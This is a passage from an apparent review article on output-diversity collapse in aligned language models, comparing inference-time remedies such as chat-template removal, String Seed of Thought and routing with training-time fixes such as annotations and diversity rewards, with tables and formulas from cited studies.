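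Even with BACo, most answers to a request remain similar. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, 15% of BACo's output had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p at the same quality score and 5% for top-p.

Four annotators found BACo's answers more diverse than the aligned model's for 79% of the NoveltyBench prompts and 64% of the WildChat prompts. They also rated BACo's answers higher for quality, at 4.0 against 2.8 out of 5 on NoveltyBench, although the reward model gave both about 5.9. The aligned model had scored 7.6 in the earlier test, so the annotators may have seen answers it generated at a raised temperature. If so, their ratings don't show that BACo writes better than an aligned model at its usual settings.

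The results for conformative decoding are more modest, as its authors acknowledge. They had five small models write 50 stories for each of 53 prompts. Stories for the same prompt became more diverse in four of the models but not in Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost the least variety in training.

Both methods need to run a base model and its aligned version together for every answer, so they don't work with closed assistants unless the developers also offer the base model. Some of BACo's simpler rules work without access to token probabilities, but they still need a base model to supply the words.

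### Removing the chat template

An aligned model may behave more like a base model if the user removes the signs of a chat. Programs normally wrap each request in a chat template, a set of special tokens and role labels that mark who is speaking. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) suspected that models learn during post-training to respond to this template with predictable answers. They gave five aligned models the same requests with the full template and as bare instructions, without changing the weights.

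The bare instruction gave more diverse output than the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. When Llama 3 8B completed short everyday stories, semantic diversity rose from 0.19 to 0.38. In a task about books, the entropy of its answers rose from 1.49 to 4.03, or from about 4 to 56 effective answers if the entropies use natural logarithms. When a model wrote 1,024 random news headlines, nearly all were about science with the template, but the bare instruction also produced many about sports, health and politics.

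Yun and colleagues also tried two intermediate formats. One kept the layout but replaced the special tokens with meaningless ones, and the other kept only the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both gave less variety than the bare instruction, so even a slight hint of conversation seems to bring back some assistant-like behavior. Peeperkorn and colleagues likewise found that a chat format gave less diverse stories than a request to continue a text.

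Without a template, a model may continue the instruction as if it were part of a document instead of answering it. The diversity scores don't detect this, so some of the measured variety may be off-topic text. In separate fine-tuning experiments, Yun and colleagues found that keeping the same format between training and use matters for maths problems and requests with strict formatting rules, but much less for knowledge questions.

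Dropping the template shows that part of the collapse depends on the format of the request. It spreads answers out, but whether it restores the base model's proportions is unknown, because the experiment did not compare the aligned models with their base versions. The method is mostly limited to people who run open-weight models, since chat services add the template automatically.

### Random strings

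Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, keep the aligned model and its template but take the randomness from a string of characters, where the model has weaker preferences. Their prompt tells the model to generate a random string and "manipulate it to sample from the target distribution", and the model decides how. One method they found in the models' reasoning adds up the characters' numerical codes and takes a remainder, which can be used to pick a random US state, for example.

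1. The model writes a string such as "k7Qz". A real one would normally be longer.
2. It converts the characters to their standard codes, 107, 55, 81 and 122, and adds them to get 365.
3. It divides by 50, the number of states, and keeps the remainder, 15.
4. It numbers the states alphabetically from 0 and answers with number 15, Kansas.

If the last character had been "a", the sum would have been 340, the remainder 40 and the answer South Dakota. The same method can produce unequal probabilities. For a 70/30 choice between A and B, the model can divide the sum by 10 and answer A if the remainder is 0 to 6. The sum of 365 leaves a remainder of 5, so the answer is A.

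The randomness still comes from the sampler, because the model writes the string one token at a time. A program could supply the string instead, which would make the source truly external. But a string written by the model can work well even if it favours some characters, since adding many of them evens out the bias. For $M$ options, the distance between the resulting distribution and a uniform one is at most

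$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2} \prod_{i=1}^{n} 2d_i$$

where $n$ is the length of the string and $d_i$ is the total variation distance of the $i$-th character's remainder from uniform. This version of the theorem assumes that $M$ is prime and that the characters are independent. Suppose the model uses the string to toss a coin, and each character's code is odd 70% of the time. With one character, the coin is off by 20 percentage points. With four it is off by 1.3 points, and with ten by only 0.005.

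The characters in a model's string are not independent, and a model that always wrote the same string would always give the same answer. A second theorem allows the characters to depend on one another, provided that none is too predictable and that the model applies a randomly chosen hash function, a rule that scrambles strings into numbers.

In tests on five models and five target distributions, the prompt reduced the error in 24 of 25 cases. The error is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL divergence but always finite. For a biased choice between two options, GPT-4o's error fell from 0.117 to 0.010. The first figure was the same in every run and is exactly the error from always picking the likelier option in a 70/30 choice. The string therefore took GPT-4o from always giving the same answer to nearly matching the target distribution, with one answer per call. None of the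 eight single-answer prompts that Jang and colleagues tried on GPT-4o did nearly as well.

String Seed of Thought imposes the distribution that the prompt specifies, regardless of what the base model would have answered. An open-ended request specifies no distribution, so the instruction is only to give "one diverse response". Misaki and Akiba report that this increases diversity on NoveltyBench without a loss of quality. But *Forty Shades of Blue* gives figures that imply a small drop in diversity in one test. Out of 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", Qwen3-8B gave about 18 different shades with an ordinary prompt and 16 with the random string. Developers of a competing method ran this test, using a single question and a small model. The result still points to a limit, because the string can only select from the options that the model generates.

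### Spacing out the draws

Another way to add variety is to change the random numbers that drive the sampler. With ordinary sampling, five calls use five independent sets of random numbers, which may all lead to the same answer. Arithmetic sampling coordinates these numbers. In effect, it arranges the possible answers around a circle, each with an arc as wide as its probability. To get $K$ answers, the program picks a random starting point and places $K$ points at equal distances around the circle. Every point is equally likely to land anywhere, so each answer on its own has exactly the distribution the model gives it, but the equal spacing prevents the points from all bunching together.

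Suppose the model gives California a probability of 95%. With 20 evenly spaced points, one always lands on another state, while 20 independent draws all return California 36% of the time. With only five points, the chance of seeing another state is 25%, hardly better than the 23% from five independent draws. An answer with probability $P$ is certain to appear once the number of evenly spaced points, $K$, is at least $1/P$. Guaranteeing the fourth coffee joke from the aligned model would take about 12,500 answers.

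*Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off* (Sato, 2026) introduces DAST, a method that puts similar tokens next to each other around the circle. In the usual order, "Christmas" and "christmas" can be far apart, so two points may land on what is effectively the same answer. Reordering the vocabulary takes at most a few minutes for each model, and the method then adds about two microseconds per token.

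Sato tested four small aligned models on ProtoQA, a set of questions such as "What do people usually do before leaving for work?" The score depends on how many surveyed people gave one of the model's three answers. Evenly spaced draws raised the score by about 2 to 4 percentage points over independent draws. The new token order contributed at most 0.33 points of that gain.

The title's claim is true in that no single answer becomes less likely to be good. For the same reason, the method does not change a collapsed distribution and only spreads out the answers the aligned model was already fairly likely to give.

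### Languages, personas and statistics from real documents

A user can also vary the request, for example by writing it in several languages or telling the model to answer as different people. Sato mentions earlier work in which prompts in several languages and cultural contexts increased diversity. Neither approach has a built-in target distribution. The answers depend on which languages or personas the user includes, and the model may still give its most likely answer for each.

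In *Mine, Sample, Render*, Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026) had models play people who ask a coding assistant for help. They sorted real users' behaviour into groups and measured coverage as the share of these groups that appeared in the simulation. Adding randomly chosen personas lowered coverage in four of five models, including GPT-5.5, where it fell from 63% to 59%. A persona's job or interests may have little to do with how someone talks to a coding assistant.

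Triaridis and colleagues argue for learning from real examples what varies and how often. Their method, Mine–Sample–Render, first has a language model compare small groups of documents and list the attributes they share or that set them apart. The model merges duplicate attributes and labels every document, which gives statistics on how often attributes occur together. For each new request, a program draws a combination of attributes from these statistics, and the aligned model writes a text with those attributes.

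In the clearest test, Triaridis and colleagues took the daily weather in ten cities in 2016 and had GPT-5-mini write a report for each day. The same model then compared the reports and recovered almost exactly the attributes behind them, such as "hot" and "windy". The researchers then generated new reports and checked them against the weather of 2017.

| Method | Coverage of real weather combinations | KL divergence from the real distribution |
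|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21% | 0.57 |
| Prompt with all the 2016 reports | 24% | 0.39 |
| Mine–Sample–Render | 68% | 0.18 |
| Drawing from the actual 2016 weather | 83% | 0.15 |

The second row shows that examples alone helped little. The model was given every report and still wrote about the same few kinds of weather. However, the test favors the method because the reports were generated from a short list of attributes, unlike a collection of jokes or short stories.

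The simulated users are a harder case, since their behaviour comes from real conversations. Here the method raised coverage from 63% to 78% for GPT-5.5 and from 30% to 73% for GPT-4o. GPT-5-mini gained less, from 46% to 56%, perhaps because it was worse at acting out the attributes.

For web pages, the method raised the Vendi score of ten designs by GPT-5.5 from 2.4 to 4.1 when the attributes came from 10,000 simple synthetic pages. With attributes from 484 more realistic pages, the score reached only 3.5, so a more realistic source doesn't necessarily give more variety. Both scores were well below the maximum of 10.

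Mine–Sample–Render imposes the distribution of the chosen documents. That distribution may resemble what a base model learned from similar documents, but the method never uses a base model. It mainly requires a suitable collection. Someone who wants varied jokes about coffee would first need many jokes about coffee, and any imbalance in the collection would carry over to the results.

### Choosing among assistants

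If one assistant gives narrow answers to a question, another may do better. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested this with 18 open models from four families. They asked each model to list as many valid answers as possible and collected 50 per question. Their measure, diversity coverage, rewards answers that are both distinct and good:

$$\text{diversity coverage} = \frac{\text{total quality of the distinct answers}}{\text{highest total possible with the same number of answers}}$$

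Of 18 models tested on open-ended questions from WildChat, the best was a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, which scored 23.8%. It was one of the smallest models, and it gave many different answers of low average quality. Choosing the best model for each question would have scored 33.0%, but that requires generating and scoring answers from all 18 models first.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained a router, a program that predicts from the question alone which model will do best. In the most successful version, each of the 18 models processes the question, and a small classifier uses the model's internal state to estimate whether that model will give the best set of answers. After training on 700 questions, the router reached 26.3%, which closes a little over a quarter of the gap between the best single model and always choosing the best model for each question. Taking half the answers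 from each of two models raised the score only to 26.7%. Training the router does not change the models' weights.

The gain mostly disappeared on a different set of questions, where the same router scored 39.3% and the model that had been best on WildChat scored 38.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Another version of the router scored 40.7%, a significant improvement. But Qwen3-14B alone scored 47.0%, so a user who knew which model suited these questions would have done better without a router.

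Routing picks the assistant that is likely to give the most distinct answers of decent quality. It is not designed to match any particular distribution, including a base model's, and all the candidate assistants may share the same gaps. Jiang and colleagues found that answers from different models are often very similar, which limits how much variety even a perfect router could add.

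## The case that the collapse must be repaired in training

Every method described so far leaves the aligned model's weights unchanged, so a plain request for a joke about coffee still gets the mugging joke. Researchers who want to repair the collapse in training object to this, and some make the stronger claim that no change at inference time can bring back what post-training removed.

### What a workaround leaves in place

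Most people type a plain request and read the first answer. They have little reason to look for a remedy, because someone who sees one joke can't tell that everyone else got the same one. Critics worry most about many people receiving the same story or the same view of a contested question, so their concern is mainly with default answers. Software that simulates survey respondents, or solves a problem many times and takes a vote, also depends on the model's default variety unless its programmer knows to add a remedy.

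The problem may also get worse as models grow. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models of up to 72 billion parameters write stories. A judge model gave each story a one-word label for each of eight attributes, such as the main character's name, the location and the genre, and the researchers measured variety by the entropy of these labels. Stories became more varied with model size among base models, but less varied among instruction-tuned models. If this trend continues, users of the largest models will need the strongest workarounds.

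One reply is that a developer could build the workaround into the product. The assistant could write five candidates out of sight and show the user one at random. This would take more computation for every request, and the developer would have to decide which requests have more than one good answer, but it would change the default without retraining. So the argument from defaults shows that the developer should act, but not that the change has to be made in training. Showing that it must be made in training requires the stronger claim, and the main evidence for that claim comes from a study of Olmo 3.

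### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The developers of Olmo 3 released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training for several lines of models that share a base model. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that include summaries, programming, maths, stories and questions on contested topics. Each model generated 16 answers to every prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95. The researchers removed any reasoning text before comparing the answers.

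Two of the lines, Think and Instruct, are assistants trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. Think learned from worked examples by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and was trained further on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, with the reasoning removed. In a third group, RL-Zero, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

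| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both assistant lines, more than half of the diversity loss came before preference training, as in Tulu 3. By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model were as diverse as about 3.4 entirely different ones, while 16 answers from either finished assistant were as diverse as about 1.8. For stories, the score fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

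The Instruct row does not show that diversity partly recovered during training. The Instruct line began from the fine-tuned Think model, which had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity. A second round of fine-tuning raised that to 62%, so more training can restore variety, at least in quantity. But on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, diversity fell further, from 0.160 to 0.129. DPO then removed most of the average gain.

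On contested questions, the Think line lost 78% of its semantic diversity. Its answers became similar in content and wording, but they still disagreed with each other more often than they agreed. A classifier estimated whether pairs of answers contradict each other, on a scale where 1 is neutral and higher values mean more contradiction. The base model scored 1.09, the Think model 1.04 and the Instruct model 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the Think model was expressing different viewpoints or was just inconsistent.

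The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that a model can become a good assistant without losing variety, because most of these models changed much less than the assistants did. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, they solved 50–61% at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. For most of them, a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97% for the finished assistants.

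One RL-Zero model, which was trained longer on programming, raised the success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from the base model's 2% to 67%. Its correct programs had a semantic diversity of 0.07, lower than the 0.12 for the base model's few correct programs and the 0.09 for the Instruct model's. Correct answers were thus also less varied in the case where reinforcement learning improved the model most.

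### How much of the lost variety was worth having

A base model's answers differ partly because many of them are wrong in different ways. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers: once over all 16 answers ($D_a$) and once over the correct ones only ($D_c$). One can then estimate what share of the loss is real narrowing:

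$$\text{share} = \frac{D_c(\text{base}) - D_c(\text{aligned})}{D_a(\text{base}) - D_a(\text{aligned})}$$

If the lost variety were all errors, correct answers would be as varied as before and the share would be zero. The formula gives these results for the finished Instruct model's scores.

| Task | Base: all / correct | Instruct: all / correct | Real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable rules) | 0.349 / 0.333 | 0.154 / 0.155 | 91% |
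| MATH, algebra | 0.146 / 0.119 | 0.057 / 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.172 / 0.135 | 0.078 / 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (basic programming) | 0.291 / 0.196 | 0.069 / 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 / 0.145 | 0.101 / 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 / 0.123 | 0.093 / 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues give somewhat lower shares in their text for IFEval (83%) and maths (57–64%). For MBPP they give 38%, which is the share these scores imply for errors, so they may have swapped the shares for errors and correct answers. All the shares are rough because the measure for correct answers covers only prompts with at least two correct answers, and for a weak model those tend to be the easier prompts.

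How much diversity a remedy should restore depends on the task. On HumanEval, nine tenths of the lost diversity came from programs that did not work, so recovering the base model's full diversity would be a mistake. On IFEval, nearly all of the lost diversity was among answers that followed the instructions, so full recovery would be close to ideal.

Even real variety among correct answers doesn't always help. When the base model answered each GSM8K problem 16 times and took the most common answer, its accuracy rose from 56% to 80%. The Think model gained only 0.4 points from voting because its answers hardly differed, but its single attempts were already right 93% of the time, more often than the base model's vote over 16 attempts.

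Stories and answers to contested questions can't be split this way, because nobody can mark them as correct. These are also the tasks where users most want variety. The judge strongly preferred the assistants' stories, which suggests that some of what disappeared was bad writing, but we don't know how much.

### What the Olmo study tested at the time of use

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning when the finished model is used. In their main test, they inserted an empty reasoning block at the start of the Think models' replies, which made the models answer without reasoning first. If reasoning first had caused the narrowing, these direct answers should have been more varied.

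They report that diversity did not recover on any task. Their own scores are less clear-cut, as these six tasks show.

| Task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| Summaries of news (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| Contested questions | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
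| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.117 | 0.060 |

Suppressing the Think model's reasoning raised diversity on 11 of the 15 tasks. The average across all 15 rose from 0.117 to 0.142, which recovers about 12% of the loss. The recovery was much larger for TL;DR and news summaries, but suppressing the reasoning also undid much of the improvement in quality. On TL;DR, the model without reasoning recovered 84% of the lost diversity, but a judge model preferred only 12.5% of its summaries to human-written references, compared with 38% when it reasoned first and 26% for the base model. On news summaries, the model without reasoning had nearly 80% of the base model's diversity and about the same judged quality.

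The experiment shows that the reasoning format is not the main cause on most tasks. It provides little evidence about the methods in the earlier sections, because Karouzos and colleagues did not try list prompts, verbalized sampling or other sampler settings on the aligned models. Their only comparison of sampler settings used the base model, to confirm that their low temperature had not distorted the results (the low temperature reduced semantic diversity by about 11%).

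They also argue that the collapse is in the weights. This is true for a direct prompt, but the same weights may give much more varied replies to a list prompt. Only testing a prompt can show how much of the lost diversity it recovers. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on Tulu 3. After DPO, its poems had a semantic diversity of 30% with verbalized sampling and 10.8% with a direct prompt, compared with 45.4% for the base model.

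Springer and colleagues also tested alternatives to the direct prompt. They asked the instruction-tuned models to brainstorm ideas and then write a story from them, or to write 2, 8 or 32 different stories in one reply. These prompts raised the entropy of the story labels, especially the requests for several stories. But in both model families the entropy stayed below that of the base models, and Springer and colleagues conclude that the right prompt would not eliminate the collapse.

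This is better evidence for the stronger claim, but the prompts did not include verbalized sampling, and the entropy measure also counts the low-quality or off-topic stories that base models often write. If bad stories account for as much of the base model's variety as failing programs do on HumanEval, a list prompt may come much closer to its variety in good stories than the comparison suggests.

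### The training objective and the training data

Typicality bias is one proposed cause of the collapse. Two others concern the objective that reinforcement learning maximises and the examples used in fine-tuning.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that successfully optimising the usual objective produces collapse. As the first section explained, at the optimum a small advantage in reward can greatly change the odds between two answers, and only equally rewarded answers keep their original relative probabilities. The objective has no term that favours spreading probability over equally good answers.

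A common proposal is to reverse the KL penalty and use $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, known as the forward direction, which heavily penalises a model for abandoning answers that the starting model gives. Karouzos and colleagues list it among the changes that might raise diversity. But according to Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, GX-Chen and colleagues found that common reward settings can concentrate the distribution in either direction. A short calculation shows why. With the forward penalty, the best solution is

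$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.3, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The usual penalty gives the better answer 95% and the forward penalty gives it 86%. The forward penalty is gentler, but it still allows a strong concentration from a small difference in reward.

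A simpler explanation is the training data. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the distribution of its examples, so a model trained on few kinds of answers learns to give few kinds. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's steep loss of diversity to its two teachers, which wrote similar answers. Their comparison can't isolate this cause, because the Think and Instruct data differ in several other ways and the Instruct line began from a Think model.

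In a more controlled test, Springer and colleagues used a large collection of synthetic short stories to make training sets of about 200,000 stories each, covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models with 2.5 billion parameters wrote about fewer topics when they were trained on fewer topics. The size of the training sets and the method stayed the same, so the variety of the data caused the difference. In other experiments, they found that a model's stories became less varied when it fitted its fine-tuning data more closely and when it had more examples to learn from.

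The two explanations cover different stages of training. GX-Chen and colleagues' argument is about rewards and KL penalties, which supervised fine-tuning lacks, so it doesn't explain the 62 points the Think line lost there. DPO does derive from a KL-penalized reward objective, and the Instruct line lost another 23 points during that stage. The Think line lost only 4, perhaps because the preferred and rejected answers were both close to what that model usually wrote, which would have left it little to learn.

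Both lines nevertheless ended up at about the same level. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data determine when and how sharply a model loses variety but not how much remains at the end, and that keeping more would probably require a different objective. This is hard to reconcile with their abstract, where they attribute the collapse to data composition. Two lines that share a base model and a fine-tuned ancestor are also limited evidence for the inference.

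One proposed repair is to drop the KL penalty, with RL-Zero as the example. But the reinforcement-learning stages of Think and Instruct had no KL penalty either, so its absence can't be why RL-Zero kept more variety. A more likely reason is that RL-Zero skipped the two training stages that come before reinforcement learning.

### Planning the answer with annotations

If fine-tuning data are too narrow, one option is to have the model learn from them how to write but not what to write about. Springer and colleagues do this with annotations, which are short tags such as a topic, a location or a person's name.

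1. Before pretraining, another language model tags every passage in the corpus. The new model learns to write tags that suit the preceding text and then a passage that suits the tags.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, each example consists of a request, the tags for its answer, and the answer. The training procedure ignores errors in predicting the tags (apart from some formatting in 0.3% of examples), so the model has little reason to change which tags it prefers.
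3. In use, the model writes tags first and then an answer that follows them. The program shows only the answer.

In one example, the ordinary fine-tuned model began a fairy tale about a girl called Alice in a tiny cottage. The annotated model first wrote tags for Baghdad and for a man called Mir Hussein, then told a story with him in it.

Springer and colleagues trained ordinary and annotated versions of models in three sizes from scratch, using the same amount of pretraining computation for both versions. The table shows the entropy of the story labels.

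| Model size | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With annotations | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The 85% they highlight is the best of the three results. Accuracy on standard benchmarks stayed within about 1.5 points of the ordinary models', so the added variety did not substantially reduce general ability.

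This remedy changes the default, because the model writes the tags without a special prompt. But the model still has to write them each time it is used. When the researchers skipped the tags, the entropy of the 2.5-billion-parameter model's stories fell to 7.01, barely above ordinary fine-tuning. The method also works poorly for repairing an existing model. At one billion parameters, adding tags only in fine-tuning gave an entropy of 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method.

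Tagging the corpus took about three days on a machine with eight H100 processors, longer than the two days it took to pretrain the largest model. Developers can reuse the tags for bigger models, however. The experiments also stop after supervised fine-tuning, so it is still unknown whether the variety would survive DPO, which removed a lot of it from the Instruct line of Olmo 3.

### Fine-tuning on what people actually say

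Skobelev and colleagues question whether fine-tuning causes collapse at all if the examples come from the right distribution. They measure variety by collision, the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. For a distribution $\pi$ it is

$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)^2$$

They then divide the model's collision by that of a target, such as the people who answered a survey. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the target, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices. A ratio below 1 means the model is more varied, which they call over-dispersion. To account for answers that are similar but not identical, they use a similarity score instead of checking for exact matches.

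They prove that the difference in collision between a target $p$ and a model $q$ can't be large if the model fits the target well:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The guarantee is loose. If people's answers spread evenly over 20 options, their collision probability is 0.05. A KL divergence of 0.01 is a close fit, but it still allows the model a collision probability of 0.15, or fewer than seven effective options.

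The experimental results were better than the bound requires. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers from three large social surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so they were much less varied than the respondents. With enough survey data, the median ratios of all four came close to 1. On human-written programs for coding problems, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides.

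These results can be reconciled with Springer and colleagues' finding that more fine-tuning data reduced variety, because in both studies the models moved towards the variety of their examples. Those examples were narrow in the mixture Springer and colleagues used to train assistants and broad in the surveys. Together, the two studies make it hard to believe that supervised fine-tuning inevitably causes collapse.

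To repair the collapse, fine-tuning of this kind needs many real answers to similar requests. Survey researchers have them, but the developer of a general assistant would need varied, good answers to almost anything a user might ask. Later reinforcement learning could also narrow the distribution again.

### Rewarding answers that differ

*Forty Shades of Blue* introduces MoDA, a method that adds variety to the reward in reinforcement learning. In each training step, the model answers the same request six times, and each time the system prompt assigns it a different number, as in "You are role 3". A reward model scores the quality of each answer. An answer that passes a quality threshold also earns a reward for its distance $d$ from the most similar of the other five:

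$$d(y_i) = \min_{j \ne i} \frac{1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)}{2}$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$. Using the nearest answer instead of the average means that one eccentric reply can't earn a reward for five near-copies. The threshold depends on how well the original model answered the same request, and it keeps the model from earning a diversity reward for gibberish. Penalties discourage excessive length and switching languages.

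MoDA's developers applied it to Qwen3-8B, an already aligned model, using 10,000 prompts. With reasoning switched off, semantic diversity on open-ended chat requests rose from 0.13 to 0.48. In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", the model named 40 different shades, up from about 18 before training. But when the model was asked to propose new research papers, diversity rose only from 0.16 to 0.18.

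Some of the gain comes from the numbered roles rather than the training. The trained model's diversity was 77% higher than that of the original model with the same role prompts. If this figure refers to the open-ended chat requests, the prompts alone raised diversity from 0.13 to about 0.27, which is roughly 40% of the total improvement.

MoDA's developers report that it beats all other methods on both diversity and quality. For the chat requests, though, they measured quality by accuracy on general benchmarks, which they ran without the role prompts, so the results don't show whether the varied answers were good. NoveltyBench scores the answers themselves. Quality on that benchmark rose from 4.6 to 5.5 with reasoning off but fell from 4.9 to 3.4 with reasoning on.

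With reasoning on, diversity on the chat requests reached 0.91, so two answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.09. That is very low for answers that should share a subject, so some of them probably strayed from the request.

MoDA also produces varied answers only when someone supplies the role numbers. Without them, the model is meant to behave much as before, which the developers consider an advantage because many questions have only one right answer. But a user who doesn't know about the roles gets little benefit, which is the same objection that critics raise against prompts. Retraining improves the default answer only if it changes how the model responds to a plain request, as annotations do.

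None of this evidence shows whether these remedies are better than verbalized sampling. Springer and colleagues compared annotated models with ordinary fine-tuning, and the prompting method in the MoDA experiments was String Seed of Thought. That method was a weak baseline: with reasoning on, it raised diversity on the chat requests only from 0.14 to 0.18. Anyone could run a fairer test on the public Olmo 3 checkpoints by requesting lists of answers, with and without probabilities, after each stage of post-training and measuring how much of the 62% is recovered.

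## Whether the recovered variety is real, and whether it is the base model's

A method can raise a diversity score without giving the user more ideas. For example, five rewordings of one joke would score higher than five exact copies. A method can also produce five jokes that really differ but that the base model would almost never have told, in which case it hasn't recovered the variety that training suppressed.

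### What a similarity of 0.8 shows

Jiang and colleagues drew the 100 requests in *Artificial Hivemind* from Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests that they filtered from WildChat. After finding an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases with ordinary settings, they repeated the test with min-p at 0.1 and a temperature of 2. Extreme repetition became rarer, but they report that 81% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.7 and 61.2% had one above 0.8. (Their chart seems to show averages per request, so the percentages may not refer to single pairs.)

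They took this as a reason to look to training. Schaeffer and colleagues quote them as writing that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". Another, milder version of the paper calls inference-time methods an important part of the solution, and its main objection is that users would have to choose and configure them.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampler's failure is not evidence about prompts and that *Artificial Hivemind* contains no evidence that retraining works. Springer and colleagues' experiments with annotations now provide some. Schaeffer and colleagues also say that min-p was never shown to increase diversity. But if both figures are averages per request, the share above 0.8 fell from 79% to 61%, so the new settings had some effect. The higher temperature may explain this, and an embedding score can't distinguish new ideas from garbled text.

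Interpreting a similarity of 0.8 requires knowing how similar answers would be without any collapse. Jiang and colleagues give one reference point, the similarity of answers to different requests, which don't share a subject. They warn that this reference point only indicates the scale.

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for a fairer comparison in answers from 43 of the original models. They measured how similar two answers to the same request are when they use different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used a clustering algorithm to separate the ideas for 50 requests. As a check, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, assigned one core idea to each answer for 15 requests, with 100 answers per request.

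| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | almost none | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (clustering) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, any ideas (the min-p test) | not reported | 81% | 61% |

A similarity of 0.7 is normal for answers with different ideas, and much of the reported convergence arises because the answers respond to the same request. But answers in the min-p test exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas did, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this remaining convergence is real.

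The size of the residual effect is uncertain in both directions. The data pool answers from 43 models, so most different-idea pairs come from two different models, while the min-p test compared answers from the same model. If a model's style makes its own answers more alike, the fair comparison value for a single model is above 0.72 and the residual effect is smaller. But all the answers came from language models, so a style common to assistants could also have raised the comparison value. People with different ideas might write less similar answers, and the residual effect would be larger if measured against theirs.

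Average similarity is also a poor measure of how the ideas are distributed. Suppose two answers with the same idea have a similarity of 0.9 and two with different ideas have 0.7. If half of the pairs share an idea, the average is 0.8. Fifty answers could reach that average with two equally common ideas, or with one idea in 36 answers and 14 other ideas that occur once each.

The metaphors about time are closer to the second pattern. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters, one around "time is a river" and one around "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 2,150 of the original answers, 90% contained a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. The rest formed a long tail, bringing the total to 144 different comparisons. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this tail matters for the remedy because a prompt can bring out alternatives that the models already produce.

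Much of the tail comes from replies that offer several metaphors at once. One model that answered with brainstormed lists supplied 37% of all the comparisons in the original data, and without it the total falls from 144 to 78. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample, 26 of the 37 comparisons never appeared in a reply that chose a single metaphor. The tail is therefore good evidence that listing metaphors can bring out other ones, but not that asking repeatedly for one metaphor would.

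The similarity between different models is also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about 8 of the 25 models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be 1 if answers resembled only others from the same model, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Nobody knows what the number would be for 25 independent writers.

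### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether changing the prompt increases variety. They asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, using the ordinary request and five rewordings, and collected 50 answers for each combination. One rewording only added the word "creative". Another asked for an original, memorable metaphor without clichés, and a third asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain. A fourth told the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and a fifth told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else.

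One of their measures is the average dissimilarity between answers, which is nearly the same as semantic diversity. Another is the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the embeddings spread in. It is computed from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the embeddings' covariance matrix:

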